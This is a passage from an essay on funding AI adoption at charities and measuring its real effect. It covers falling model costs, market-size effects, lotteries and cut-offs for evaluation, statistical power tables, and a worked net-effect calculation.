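The slower rate is probably more relevant to a charity that mainly drafts and summarises, since AI has done both well for years. Even at that rate, the work that $2,500 of credits buys today would cost about $530 in a year, so a funder who gives credits now is paying nearly five times as much for the charity to get that work done a year sooner.

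But the price of the model is often a small part of the cost of using it. AI Consult costs Penda Health about 4 cents per patient, so a free model would save only that much. The clinic would still have to train its staff and check that the advice was safe. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

Cheaper models may therefore reduce the value of credits without speeding up adoption much at a charity that lacks skilled staff. A fellow's $85,000 salary will not fall 13-fold by next year either. If the charity is short of staff time, a fellow could bring adoption forward by more than credits would, but at a much higher cost.

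### When a few months matter

A food bank that adopts AI nine months early provides slightly better service for those nine months. In other cases, a short delay can do lasting harm.

Suppose that in six months, debt collectors in one city will start using AI to file lawsuits. Each month after that, 100 extra people will lose their cases unless the local legal aid charity uses AI to keep up. If the charity adopts AI in a year, 600 extra people will already have lost. If it adopts AI in three months, it will be ready before the first AI-filed lawsuit arrives.

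Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, make a similar argument about much larger dangers. They want to speed up uses of AI that could help humanity survive severe risks, including risks from AI itself. They argue that a temporary boost could be vital if it provides a key capability in time for a major challenge. The boost could also last longer if early progress makes later progress easier.

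They concede that strong, long-lasting boosts are hard to achieve, for reasons that also apply to charities:

- Companies may already be pursuing the best opportunities, or may do less because a funder is doing the work.
- Falling costs may make the work trivially easy to repeat later.
- New AI systems may make the work irrelevant, as deep learning did to earlier translation tools.

A Claude Corps fellow might spend three months building a tool to sort a charity's case files, and the next Claude model might be able to sort them without the tool. If the fellow also corrects the files and labels them consistently, the charity can use them with any later model. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt likewise prefer good datasets to software built around a particular model.

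They think acceleration is more promising where companies have little incentive to act, or where the work is slow to automate because it depends on people. Legal aid and community health seem to qualify. Companies may also take a year or two to adjust to a funder's investment, so a boost can be useful in the meantime even if they eventually cancel it out.

The argument carries over best to charities that face a deadline or an opponent who is also adopting AI. A funder who relies on it should be able to name the event that makes an early start important. Without such an event, adopting nine months sooner is worth 75 units per organisation, as in the first example.

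Speeding up beneficial uses could also attract investment that speeds up AI progress in general, leaving society less time to prepare for dangerous systems. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect this effect to be very small for uses that contribute little to AI research. Sorting a clinic's phone calls is surely one such use.

### Adopting in a hurry

Early adoption can be safer than late adoption. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) argues that the US federal government should adopt AI gradually, so that agencies have time to develop expertise, test systems and add safeguards. An agency that waits may have to adopt AI in a rush during a crisis, when the systems are more powerful and suppliers have more bargaining power.

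A charity could face the same problem if it lost a large grant and had to do its usual work with half its staff. A programme that helped it start using AI a year earlier would have given it time to learn which tasks AI does badly.

But a programme can itself cause the rush. Forethought warns that loud advocacy may lead agencies to buy weak tools or ignore security concerns. A fellow who has to leave after a year may also feel pressure to launch a tool before it is ready. Even steady adoption could backfire if officials become used to the risks or want more automation than they can safely manage.

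In the first example, adopting nine months early is worth 75 units to each organisation. If a rushed launch does 100 units of harm, perhaps by giving clients the wrong appeal deadline, the organisation ends up worse off than if it had waited. If this happens at 120 of the 400 organisations, the programme's gain falls from 30,000 units to 18,000. Evaluators should subtract only the harm that a later launch would have avoided, since late adopters make mistakes too.

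Forethought recommends that agencies have backup systems and qualified staff who can take over if an automated system fails. For a legal aid charity, this could be as simple as making sure caseworkers still know how to interview a new client without the AI.

### How demand changes what developers build

Developers have more reason to make a product if more people will pay for it. Economists call this the market-size effect. It is hard to measure because a good product also increases the number of buyers.

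Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using changes in the age of the American population. As the baby boomers aged, the market shrank for drugs that young people use and grew for drugs that middle-aged people use. New drugs could not have caused the baby boom, so any link between these changes in market size and new drugs should reflect the effect of demand.

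When the potential market for a type of drug, which counts only changes in the number and income of likely users, grew by 1 per cent, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4 per cent. Actual spending also rose by about 4 per cent, so new drugs increased roughly in proportion to spending.

Later estimates are lower. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2014) used worldwide sales and found that a 10 per cent larger market led to about 2.3 per cent more new drugs. Each additional drug required an extra $2.5 billion in revenue on average. An AI product for charities costs far less to develop and needs no ten-year wait for approval, so developers could respond sooner and to a much smaller market. The drug studies are better evidence that demand influences developers than of how strong that influence would be in AI.

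A funder can also create demand before a product is available. As Acemoglu and Linn note, the economist Michael Kremer has argued that companies do too little research on diseases such as malaria because patients can't pay much. In a purchase commitment, funders promise to pay for a product if a company supplies one that meets their standard.

In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. These vaccines protect against a common cause of pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers received a subsidy on early doses and in return had to supply later ones at a low, capped price. They had already developed such vaccines for rich countries, so the commitment probably did more to expand production than to start new research.

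Manufacturers knew from the vaccine commitment what to supply and how much they could earn. The People-First AI Fund and Claude Corps let each organisation decide what it needs. This is sensible for the organisations but gives developers a much weaker signal. To imitate the vaccine commitment, a funder could promise to buy subscriptions for 400 legal aid charities if a developer produced a tool that filled in court forms to an agreed standard of accuracy.

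### When charities are a large enough market

Acemoglu and Linn have a simple model of how many new products a market will attract:

New products per year = max{δ × π − r, 0}

Here δ is the average number of new products that a dollar of research produces, π is the yearly profit from having the best product, and r is the interest rate. If the profit does not cover the interest on development costs, nobody develops anything.

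Suppose the court-form tool costs $1 million to develop, the interest rate is 10 per cent and each charity that buys the tool brings in $500 of profit a year. Profit from up to 200 charities would not exceed the $100,000 of yearly interest, so the model predicts no new products. With 300 charities, it predicts one every 20 years on average, and with 400, one every ten. In the model, a programme that raises the number of buyers from 50 to 150 therefore has no effect on the rate of new products, while one that raises it from 300 to 400 doubles the rate.

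The number of buyers matters only if they want something that other customers don't. Most charities use AI to draft and summarise, as ordinary firms do. If they buy more of the same tools, they add very little to a huge market, and developers have no reason to change what they build. The $2.5 million of Claude access in Claude Corps is also far too little to influence the design of Claude through sales alone.

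In a specialised market, a few hundred charities could make up most of the customers. Legal aid charities may be the main buyers of software for poor tenants, and community health programmes the main buyers of medical advice in a language that few wealthy people speak. Mozilla Ventures' investment in Lelapa AI helped a supplier of African language technology, but the company will also need customers. Unlike Claude credits, an unrestricted grant could create customers by letting charities buy the company's products.

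Falling development costs make this kind of steering easier but less necessary. If AI cuts the cost of building the court-form tool to $100,000, the developer needs only a little over 20 customers. A small programme could then create a market, but there is a good chance 20 charities would have bought the tool anyway. One charity might build it alone and share it.

### Changing the technology or giving people money

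Economists have also studied how a government might steer technology directly. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) observe that competitive firms choose whatever technology produces the most, regardless of who receives the income. A government that could move money between people at no cost would choose the same technology and then redistribute the income. A government that can't may do better to choose a technology that produces less but leaves poor people better off.

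Suppose firms can choose between two AI systems. The first produces 100, with 20 going to workers and 80 to owners. The second produces 95, with 35 going to workers and 60 to owners. Firms choose the first. A government could then tax the owners to give workers another 15, but some of the money would be lost to administration and reduced effort. If more than a quarter is lost, owners have to give up more than 20 to provide the 15, and everyone could do better with the second system.

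Korinek and Stiglitz focus mainly on jobs and wages, but they also find that poor people gain when technology improves the goods they buy most. This finding is the part of their model closest to what AI adoption programmes are trying to do. Their list of those who can steer technology includes entrepreneurs, unions, and governments that fund research or set taxes. It does not include early customers, although their spending could also influence entrepreneurs.

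The latest version of *Steering Technological Progress* (2026) finds that steering is worth more where the social safety net is less efficient. Its value rises as technology makes labour less valuable, but only up to a point, after which it falls and giving people money becomes the better policy. An AI funder could make the same comparison by asking whether a tool for low-income families would help them more than receiving its cost in cash. Cash will often be hard to beat, but a tool may help more when it provides something families can't easily buy, such as a correct diagnosis where there is no doctor.

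### Learning from early adopters

A programme could have a much larger effect if other organisations copied the ones it supported. Suppose every two adopters lead one more organisation to adopt nine months early, and the new adopters are copied at the same rate. The original 400 organisations then lead to 200 more, then 100, and so on, which doubles the total gain to 60,000 units. If it takes ten adopters to lead one more, the total gain is only about 33,000.

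There is little direct evidence on how often charities copy each other's use of AI, and the evidence from businesses is mixed. In the Chinese markets, firms that no loan officer had visited heard about the loan from others, though apparently not from their closest rivals. In the Kenyan markets, there is no clear sign that women learned from neighbours who had taken the business course.

Examples seem to work better when someone collects and explains them, as in the INSEAD workshops that led startups to find more uses for AI. Those startups already had tools and training, so a charity without either might learn less from the same examples.

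An example also has to benefit whoever copies it. Acemoglu and Linn cite Zvi Griliches's study of how hybrid maize spread among American farmers, which is consistent with adoption depending on profit. Charities don't seek profit, but their directors will still want to know whether a tool helped more clients and what it cost. Penda's published instructions for its AI model and the trial that measured what happened to Penda's patients are useful for this reason.

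A failure at one organisation can also delay adoption at others. If a well-known charity gives clients bad legal advice through an AI system and ten others postpone their plans by nine months as a result, they lose 750 units between them, as much as the programme gained at ten of its successful adopters. The delay may be worthwhile if it leads them to test their own systems properly.

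## Measuring what a programme changed

Few impact funds try to find out what would have happened without their money. In *What Impact Funds in Africa Really Measure*, written for FERDI, a French foundation for development research, Léon and Benaïssa (2026) checked the public documents of 250 funds against 36 yes-or-no questions. The average fund scored 11. Almost every fund named the people it wanted to help, but only 16 did more than describe projects, publish raw figures or compare results with an earlier date or a target. Only three funds used a counterfactual according to the paper's detailed count, while its summary gives the looser figure of fewer than one in ten.

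Some of the 16 multiply a company's results by the share of its assets that they paid for. A fund that paid for a tenth of a clinic's assets would claim a tenth of its patients. This stops several investors from each claiming every patient, but the fund should claim none of them if another investor would have provided the money, and could claim all of them if the clinic would otherwise have closed.

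The three funds with a counterfactual are Root Capital, Jasmine Social Investments and Gawa. Only Root Capital explains how it built one. In Ghana, it introduced financial training for sorghum farmers to villages in random order, so that villages still waiting could serve as a comparison. The trial tested the training, but not whether the fund's loans were additional.

Some funds show their impact reports only to investors, so the true number may be higher. But a fund with a good comparison group would have little reason to hide it.

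### Counts, projections and measured outcomes

Most funders of AI adoption report counts or projections. The GitLab Foundation, a philanthropy that aims to raise people's lifetime earnings, runs an AI fund that chose 16 organisations from more than 800 applicants. Each receives $250,000, credits and six months of help from OpenAI engineers. One grantee plans to deliver AI-enhanced weather forecasts to 100 million farmers, a count that would include farmers who receive a forecast but plant on the same day as before.

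The foundation projects benefits for far fewer people. It expects $4 million of grants to raise the earnings of 27,478 people by $1,735 a year each, or $52,035 each over a lifetime, for a total of $1,429,818,676.

The GitLab Foundation's *North Star ROI Methodology* says staff normally count 30 years of extra earnings and discount them by 3 per cent a year. The published lifetime gain is 30 times the yearly gain, so it seems to leave out the discount. The total would be about $934 million with the 3 per cent discount, and about $449 million with the 10 per cent discount the foundation used until 2025. All three totals are based on the same pay rise for the same people.

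The foundation tries to subtract what people would have earned without the grantee's help. For a programme that keeps computer science students from dropping out, it compared their starting salaries of $62,000 with the estimated $51,000 they would have earned otherwise. It bases such estimates on grantees' records, public statistics and published research, and admits that some assumptions are hard to validate.

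The funder makes much stronger assumptions about the effect of its own money. If it gives an unrestricted $1 million to an organisation with a $10 million budget and 10,000 clients, it credits the grant with 1,000 of those clients. That is right only if the organisation would otherwise have had $1 million less and served 1,000 fewer people. The method also doesn't subtract the earnings a job applicant loses when someone the programme trained gets the job instead.

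The fund may still be a bargain. If only 1 per cent of the projected gain appears, people will earn an extra $14 million for $4 million in grants. But a funder can't work out from the projection whether to expect 1 per cent or nothing.

Measured outcomes are better evidence if it is clear what caused them. Intelehealth, a telemedicine organisation, is in the Agency Fund's 2026 accelerator. In early evaluations, its AI tool cut consultation times by 47 per cent and improved the accuracy of diagnoses by 12 per cent and of treatment plans by 53 per cent. Intelehealth already had these results when it joined, so they are evidence about the tool, not the accelerator. The Agency Fund says it hasn't "quite answered" whether generative AI can expand human welfare, the question it set for its first cohort.

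### Lotteries and cut-offs

A funder with more good applicants than it can fund can choose some of them by lottery. The People-First AI Fund had nearly 3,000 applicants and made 208 grants in its first wave. If reviewers had found 600 applicants good enough, the OpenAI Foundation could have drawn the 208 at random and surveyed the other 392 a year later. The share of those 392 that had adopted AI would be a good estimate of p0, and the number that had found the money elsewhere would indicate how replaceable the grants were.

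Staff who think a lottery wastes their judgement could fund the best 100 applicants outright and draw the other 108 by lottery from the next 400. If reviewers can't reliably tell the 150th applicant from the 250th, the lottery would choose charities nearly as good as the ones they would have picked. The result would apply only to borderline applicants, but those are the ones a larger budget would fund. The lottery also wouldn't leave more charities without a grant, since the fund has to turn most of them away anyway.

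Large investments are harder to randomise. Carter, Van de Sijpe and Calel (2018), in *The Elusive Quest for Additionality*, point out that European development finance institutions, which invest public money in companies in poorer countries, averaged just under $10 million per deal in sub-Saharan Africa in 2015. Funders are unlikely to allocate sums that large at random. Carter et al. consider randomisation plausible when a funder makes many small investments, and $195,000 grants to charities seem to qualify.

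If the funder has already chosen which charities to support, it may still be able to estimate the grant's effect from the reviewers' scores. Suppose it accepted every charity that scored at least 80 out of 100. Charities that scored 80 or 81 are probably much like those that scored 78 or 79, so a sudden jump in AI adoption at 80 would be evidence that the grant caused it.

This comparison fails if reviewers raised their favourites' scores to get them past the cut-off, or if the fund accepted low scorers to get a better spread of states. It also uses only the applicants near the cut-off. But it needs no advance planning beyond keeping the scores and asking unsuccessful applicants to answer a survey, so it could still work for a round that is already over.

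### What Claude Corps has announced

Anthropic has promised to measure "rigorously" how far hosts advance their missions and how fellows' skills and careers develop. Neither its announcement nor that of the evaluator, Social Finance (*Building AI Leaders for the Public Good*), names a comparison group.

Hosts describe how they use AI now when they apply to the programme, which gives a rough baseline. They also commit, on Anthropic's application form, to defining a good outcome before the fellowship begins and to sending short monthly updates. An evaluator could use this information to see whether hosts improved, but not whether the programme caused the improvement, because many charities will be using AI better in a year without a fellow.

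Hosts start on three different dates, so until August 2027 evaluators could estimate the programme's effect by comparing hosts that have fellows with hosts that are waiting for them. If hosts take 2.5 fellows each on average, about 40 hosts started in October 2026, 120 will start in March 2027 and 240 in August.

For a fair comparison, Anthropic would have to assign start dates at random, because charities that applied first may be keener on AI and Anthropic excluded fully remote organisations from the first cohort. The application asks hosts to tick every start date they could accept, so if Anthropic has not yet settled the March group, it could draw lots among the hosts that are free in both March and August.

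Waiting for a fellow can change a host's behaviour. A food bank that expects a fellow in August may postpone an AI project it would otherwise have started in April, which would make the programme look better than it is. The waiting hosts are also already Claude customers, so the comparison would measure the value of a fellow and the accompanying support, not the value of access to Claude.

The comparison also ends early, when the August group begins. That leaves about four months for the March hosts, whose fellows start work at the end of that month, and about nine for the October hosts. Neither period is long enough to see whether a charity keeps using what its fellow built after the fellow leaves.

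If Anthropic makes its first-year decision about the programme's future in October 2027, only about 100 of the 1,000 fellows will have finished.

### How many organisations a trial needs

A trial can miss a real effect if it has too few organisations. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. The smallest effect that meets this standard is roughly:

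Smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(1/n1 + 1/n2)

Here n1 is the number of supported organisations and n2 is the number in the comparison group. The result is in standard deviations, which measure how much organisations differ from each other. For example, if legal aid charities handle an average of 1,000 cases a year, with a standard deviation of 500, an effect of 0.40 means 200 extra cases a year.

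| Comparison | Supported | Not supported | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 100 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Large trial | 400 | 400 | 0.20 |
| People-First lottery among 600 applicants | 208 | 392 | 0.24 |
| People-First lottery for the last 108 grants | 108 | 292 | 0.32 |
| People-First cut-off, 60 charities on each side | 60 | 60 | at least 0.51 |
| Claude Corps, October hosts against August hosts | 40 | 240 | 0.48 |
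| Claude Corps, March hosts against August hosts | 120 | 240 | 0.31 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many organisations. Enlarging only the comparison group soon stops helping. With 208 grantees, the People-First AI Fund could not reliably detect an effect smaller than 0.19 standard deviations, even if it compared them with every other charity in America.

Effects on adoption are much easier to detect than effects on clients, so a programme can have good evidence that it spread AI and almost none about whether anybody benefited. If support raises adoption from 40 to 70 per cent, a trial needs only about 40 charities in each group to detect the increase. Suppose adopting AI improves a charity's service by 0.5 standard deviations. Support changes the decision of only three charities in ten, so the average improvement across all supported charities is 0.15 standard deviations,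 and the trial needs about 700 charities in each group to detect it.

A programme's effect is harder to detect when a few organisations account for most of the gain. If support helps every legal aid charity handle 200 more cases, a trial with 100 charities in each group has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If one charity in ten gains 2,000 cases and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is still 200, but the chance falls to about 58 per cent because results vary much more among the supported charities. The trial would then need about 170 charities in each group to get back to 80 per cent, or about 480 if one charity in 50 gains 10,000 cases and the rest gain nothing.

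Measuring each charity's caseload before the programme starts can let a trial detect much smaller effects. If the earlier caseload has a correlation of 0.7 with the later one, adjusting for it lowers the smallest detectable effect with 100 charities in each group from 0.40 to 0.28, which is almost as good as doubling the trial's size. The adjustment helps less when a few charities gain far more than the rest, unless the earlier figures predict which ones.

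Claude Corps is in a better position to study its young fellows than the charities that host them, so its evaluation may produce much more evidence about the fellows' careers than about the charities. Comparing 1,000 fellows with 1,000 equally qualified applicants rejected by lottery could detect an effect of 0.13 standard deviations on later earnings.

### Randomising whole cities

None of these designs measures what rivals lose. To estimate that loss (d), Claude Corps could have used a design like those in the studies of Chinese loans and Kenyan business training. For example, it could have placed fellows with five charities in each of 80 randomly chosen cities and followed similar charities in another 80 cities without fellows.

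Charities in the same city tend to resemble each other, so five from one city provide less information than five from different cities. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the smallest detectable effect with 400 charities in each group rises from 0.20 to 0.23. That small increase is worth accepting for an estimate of d, although the losses at neighbouring charities may be too small to detect.

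Public records could make a programme's effects easier to measure. For example, evaluators could use court data to check whether evictions fell across a supported city, without tracing which charity helped which tenant. The main obstacle is how programmes choose organisations. Anthropic looks for a wide geographic spread, which is fair to the country but leaves few places with enough host organisations to have a noticeable local effect.

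### Tools and comparison groups that keep changing

A charity that accepted free help with AI has a reason to say it uses AI a lot, so usage records are more reliable than surveys. With hosts' permission, Anthropic could probably count how many of their staff use Claude each week, because hosts give it their account numbers when they apply. But if a charity switches from ChatGPT to Claude, those records will count it as a new adopter even though it already used AI. An evaluator would also need records or careful surveys of the use of every other AI tool, for both the hosts and the comparison group.

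The tools also change during the study. A fellow who starts in August 2027 will probably work with a better model than one who started in October 2026, so comparing the two cohorts' first years would mix up the fellow's effect with the model's. Comparing hosts and waiting charities on the same date avoids this, since both have access to the same models. The result will still be out of date when published, though a trial of skilled help will be less outdated than a trial of one chatbot.

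Charities in the comparison group will adopt AI on their own. If the share of supported charities using AI stays at 70 per cent while the share in the comparison group rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 10. A trial then needs about 350 charities in each group, instead of 40, to detect the difference.

Evaluators should keep the comparison charities that adopted AI, because p0 is meant to count them. The shrinking gap may only mean that the programme brought adoption forward, so evaluators should also record when each charity began regular use. But the gap will understate the programme's effect if comparison charities copy tools that a fellow built. Anthropic's plan to release some of the programme's technology makes such copying more likely.

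### Missions with no common unit

The Claude Corps hosts include a food bank in Texas and a charity that surveys reefs in Florida, and no single outcome suits both. The application form lists 16 areas of work, and 400 hosts divided evenly among them would leave 25 in each. Even with 25 comparison charities per area, a trial within one area could detect only a very large effect, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

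Outcomes can be combined by giving each a money value, but the result depends heavily on the prices used. Léon and Benaïssa consider a €1 million investment that avoids 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide over ten years. The social return is 3.5 per cent at €30 a tonne, 6.3 per cent at €60 and 9.2 per cent at €90. Unlike carbon, which has a market price in some places, a surveyed reef has none.

Anthropic could count how many hosts achieve the good outcome they defined before their fellow arrived. This measure allows for differences between missions but favours hosts that set modest targets. The waiting charities would also have to set targets before anyone knew who would get a fellow first. Staff hours saved are easier to compare, but the surveys of non-profits suggest that these savings often don't benefit the people a charity serves.

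A funder could also study one field in depth. It would probably learn more from 200 legal aid charities that share one measure, such as the number of tenants who keep their homes, than from 400 assorted hosts, each with its own measure.

### When there is no experiment

Without an experiment, researchers can look for additionality in aggregate data, for example by checking whether total investment is higher in countries where development finance institutions invest more. These institutions invest $90 billion a year, according to the journal version of *The elusive quest for additionality* (Carter, Van de Sijpe and Calel, 2021).

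Carter and colleagues tested this approach on simulated data, so they knew how many deals were additional. Standard statistical methods often gave the wrong answer, and so did some of the more elaborate methods that economists use to separate cause from correlation. The size and even the direction of the error depended on how the institutions chose their projects.

These institutions respond to demand, which makes their effect on investment hard to measure. If companies ask for public money mainly where private investors are scarce, public money will be highest where total investment is lowest, and the institutions will seem to drive investment away even if none of their deals would have happened without them. If a booming economy attracts both kinds of investor, the institutions will seem to raise investment even if they only take deals from private funds. Carter, writing on the Center for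 Global Development's website, calls a reliable estimate from investment data "all but impossible".

National figures on AI adoption would have the same problem, because charities in cities with many software engineers may be more likely both to apply for AI grants and to adopt AI without them.

Data on individual companies don't solve this problem either. An institution's deals may look just like private ones even though private investors had turned them down for reasons that no database records. The deals may also look quite different because the institution took every deal of a certain kind and left none for anyone else. Both possibilities weaken the conclusions one can draw from comparisons of impact investors' portfolios with conventional ones, such as the comparison by Cole and colleagues.

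Carter and colleagues also warn against counting other public funders as part of the counterfactual. If either of two public funders would have made an investment that no private investor wanted, each looks replaceable, even though the investment would not have happened without them. The same problem could arise in a People-First lottery if many of the unsuccessful charities got a similar grant from another AI fund.

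They suggest estimating the probability that each investment is additional. Suppose a funder first estimates a 30 per cent chance that a clinic could not adopt AI without help, then learns that three other funders have refused it. If 60 per cent of clinics that need help have been refused this way, and 15 per cent of clinics that don't need help, the chance rises to 63 per cent. The percentages are partly guesswork, but writing them down lets other people challenge them.

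Impact Fund Denmark, the Danish state's development investor, assesses what each investment would change before making it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says the fund worked with economists at the University of Copenhagen on a "constraints tree" of reasons private investors might stay away, such as weak banks, poor infrastructure or missing information. Staff look up international data on each barrier in the country concerned. They then ask whether the company could get enough capital on suitable terms, whether the fund's presence would bring in other investors, and what society would gain. The team must set this out in a credible written account, backed by evidence, before the fund invests.

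A yes-or-no verdict on whether an investment is additional leaves out how likely that is. If a fund makes 100 investments that each have a 60 per cent chance of being additional, it can label all 100 additional when it should expect only about 60 to be. The people who want to make the deal also write the case for it. Carter and colleagues caution that neither investors' nor companies' own accounts are definitive.

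A funder of AI adoption could use a similar tree for charities, with branches for money, skills, messy records and reluctant boards. It could then test its judgement by predicting which unsuccessful applicants would adopt AI anyway and checking a year later. If half of the charities it had judged unable to adopt AI without help had done so, it would know to trust its judgement less.

### A worked net effect

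In this invented example, a programme supports 400 organisations and 70 per cent of them adopt AI. Each adopter produces 100 units of benefit, so the funder announces 28,000 units. But 40 per cent would have adopted AI anyway (p0 = 0.4), crowding-out offsets 30 per cent of the support (c = 0.3), and each unit of an adopter's output displaces half a unit from rivals (d = 0.5) whose output was worth 60 on the same scale (bR = 60).

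| Step | Calculation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Headline claim | 400 × 0.7 × 100 | 28,000 |
| Subtract adoption that would have happened anyway | 400 × (0.7 − 0.4) × 100 | 12,000 |
| Subtract crowding out | 12,000 × (1 − 0.3) | 8,400 |
| Subtract displacement | 0.7 × 400 × 0.3 × (100 − 0.5 × 60) | 5,880 |

The programme's net effect is about a fifth of the headline figure. Subtracting what would have happened without the programme makes the largest difference, removing 57 per cent of the headline figure. Crowding out and displacement then each remove 30 per cent of what is left.

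Changing one input at a time shows how much depends on each:

| Input | Value used | Net effect with a lower value | Net effect with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption with support (p1) | 0.7 | 1,960 (0.5) | 9,800 (0.9) |
| Adoption without support (p0) | 0.4 | 9,800 (0.2) | 1,960 (0.6) |
| Benefit per adopter (bM) | 100 | 1,680 (50) | 10,080 (150) |
| Crowding out (c) | 0.3 | 8,400 (0) | 3,360 (0.6) |
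| Displacement (d) | 0.5 | 8,400 (0) | 3,360 (1) |
| Value of rivals' output (bR) | 60 | 7,140 (30) | 4,620 (90) |

p1 and p0 matter equally, but p0 is much harder to find, so that is where money for evaluation should go first. The benefit per adopter matters about as much and is even harder to measure, for the reasons of sample size and common units above.

If the rivals were doing harm, so that bR is −60, the net effect rises to 10,920. A funder can therefore nearly double the estimated effect just by assuming that the rivals do harm.

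If the true gap is 0.3, a lottery with 100 organisations in each group would estimate p1 − p0 as between about 0.17 and 0.43. Even if every other input were known exactly, the net effect could then be anything from 3,300 to 8,500. With 400 organisations in each group, the range would narrow to between 4,600 and 7,200. Either trial would leave a lot of uncertainty, but even the smaller one would rule out 28,000.
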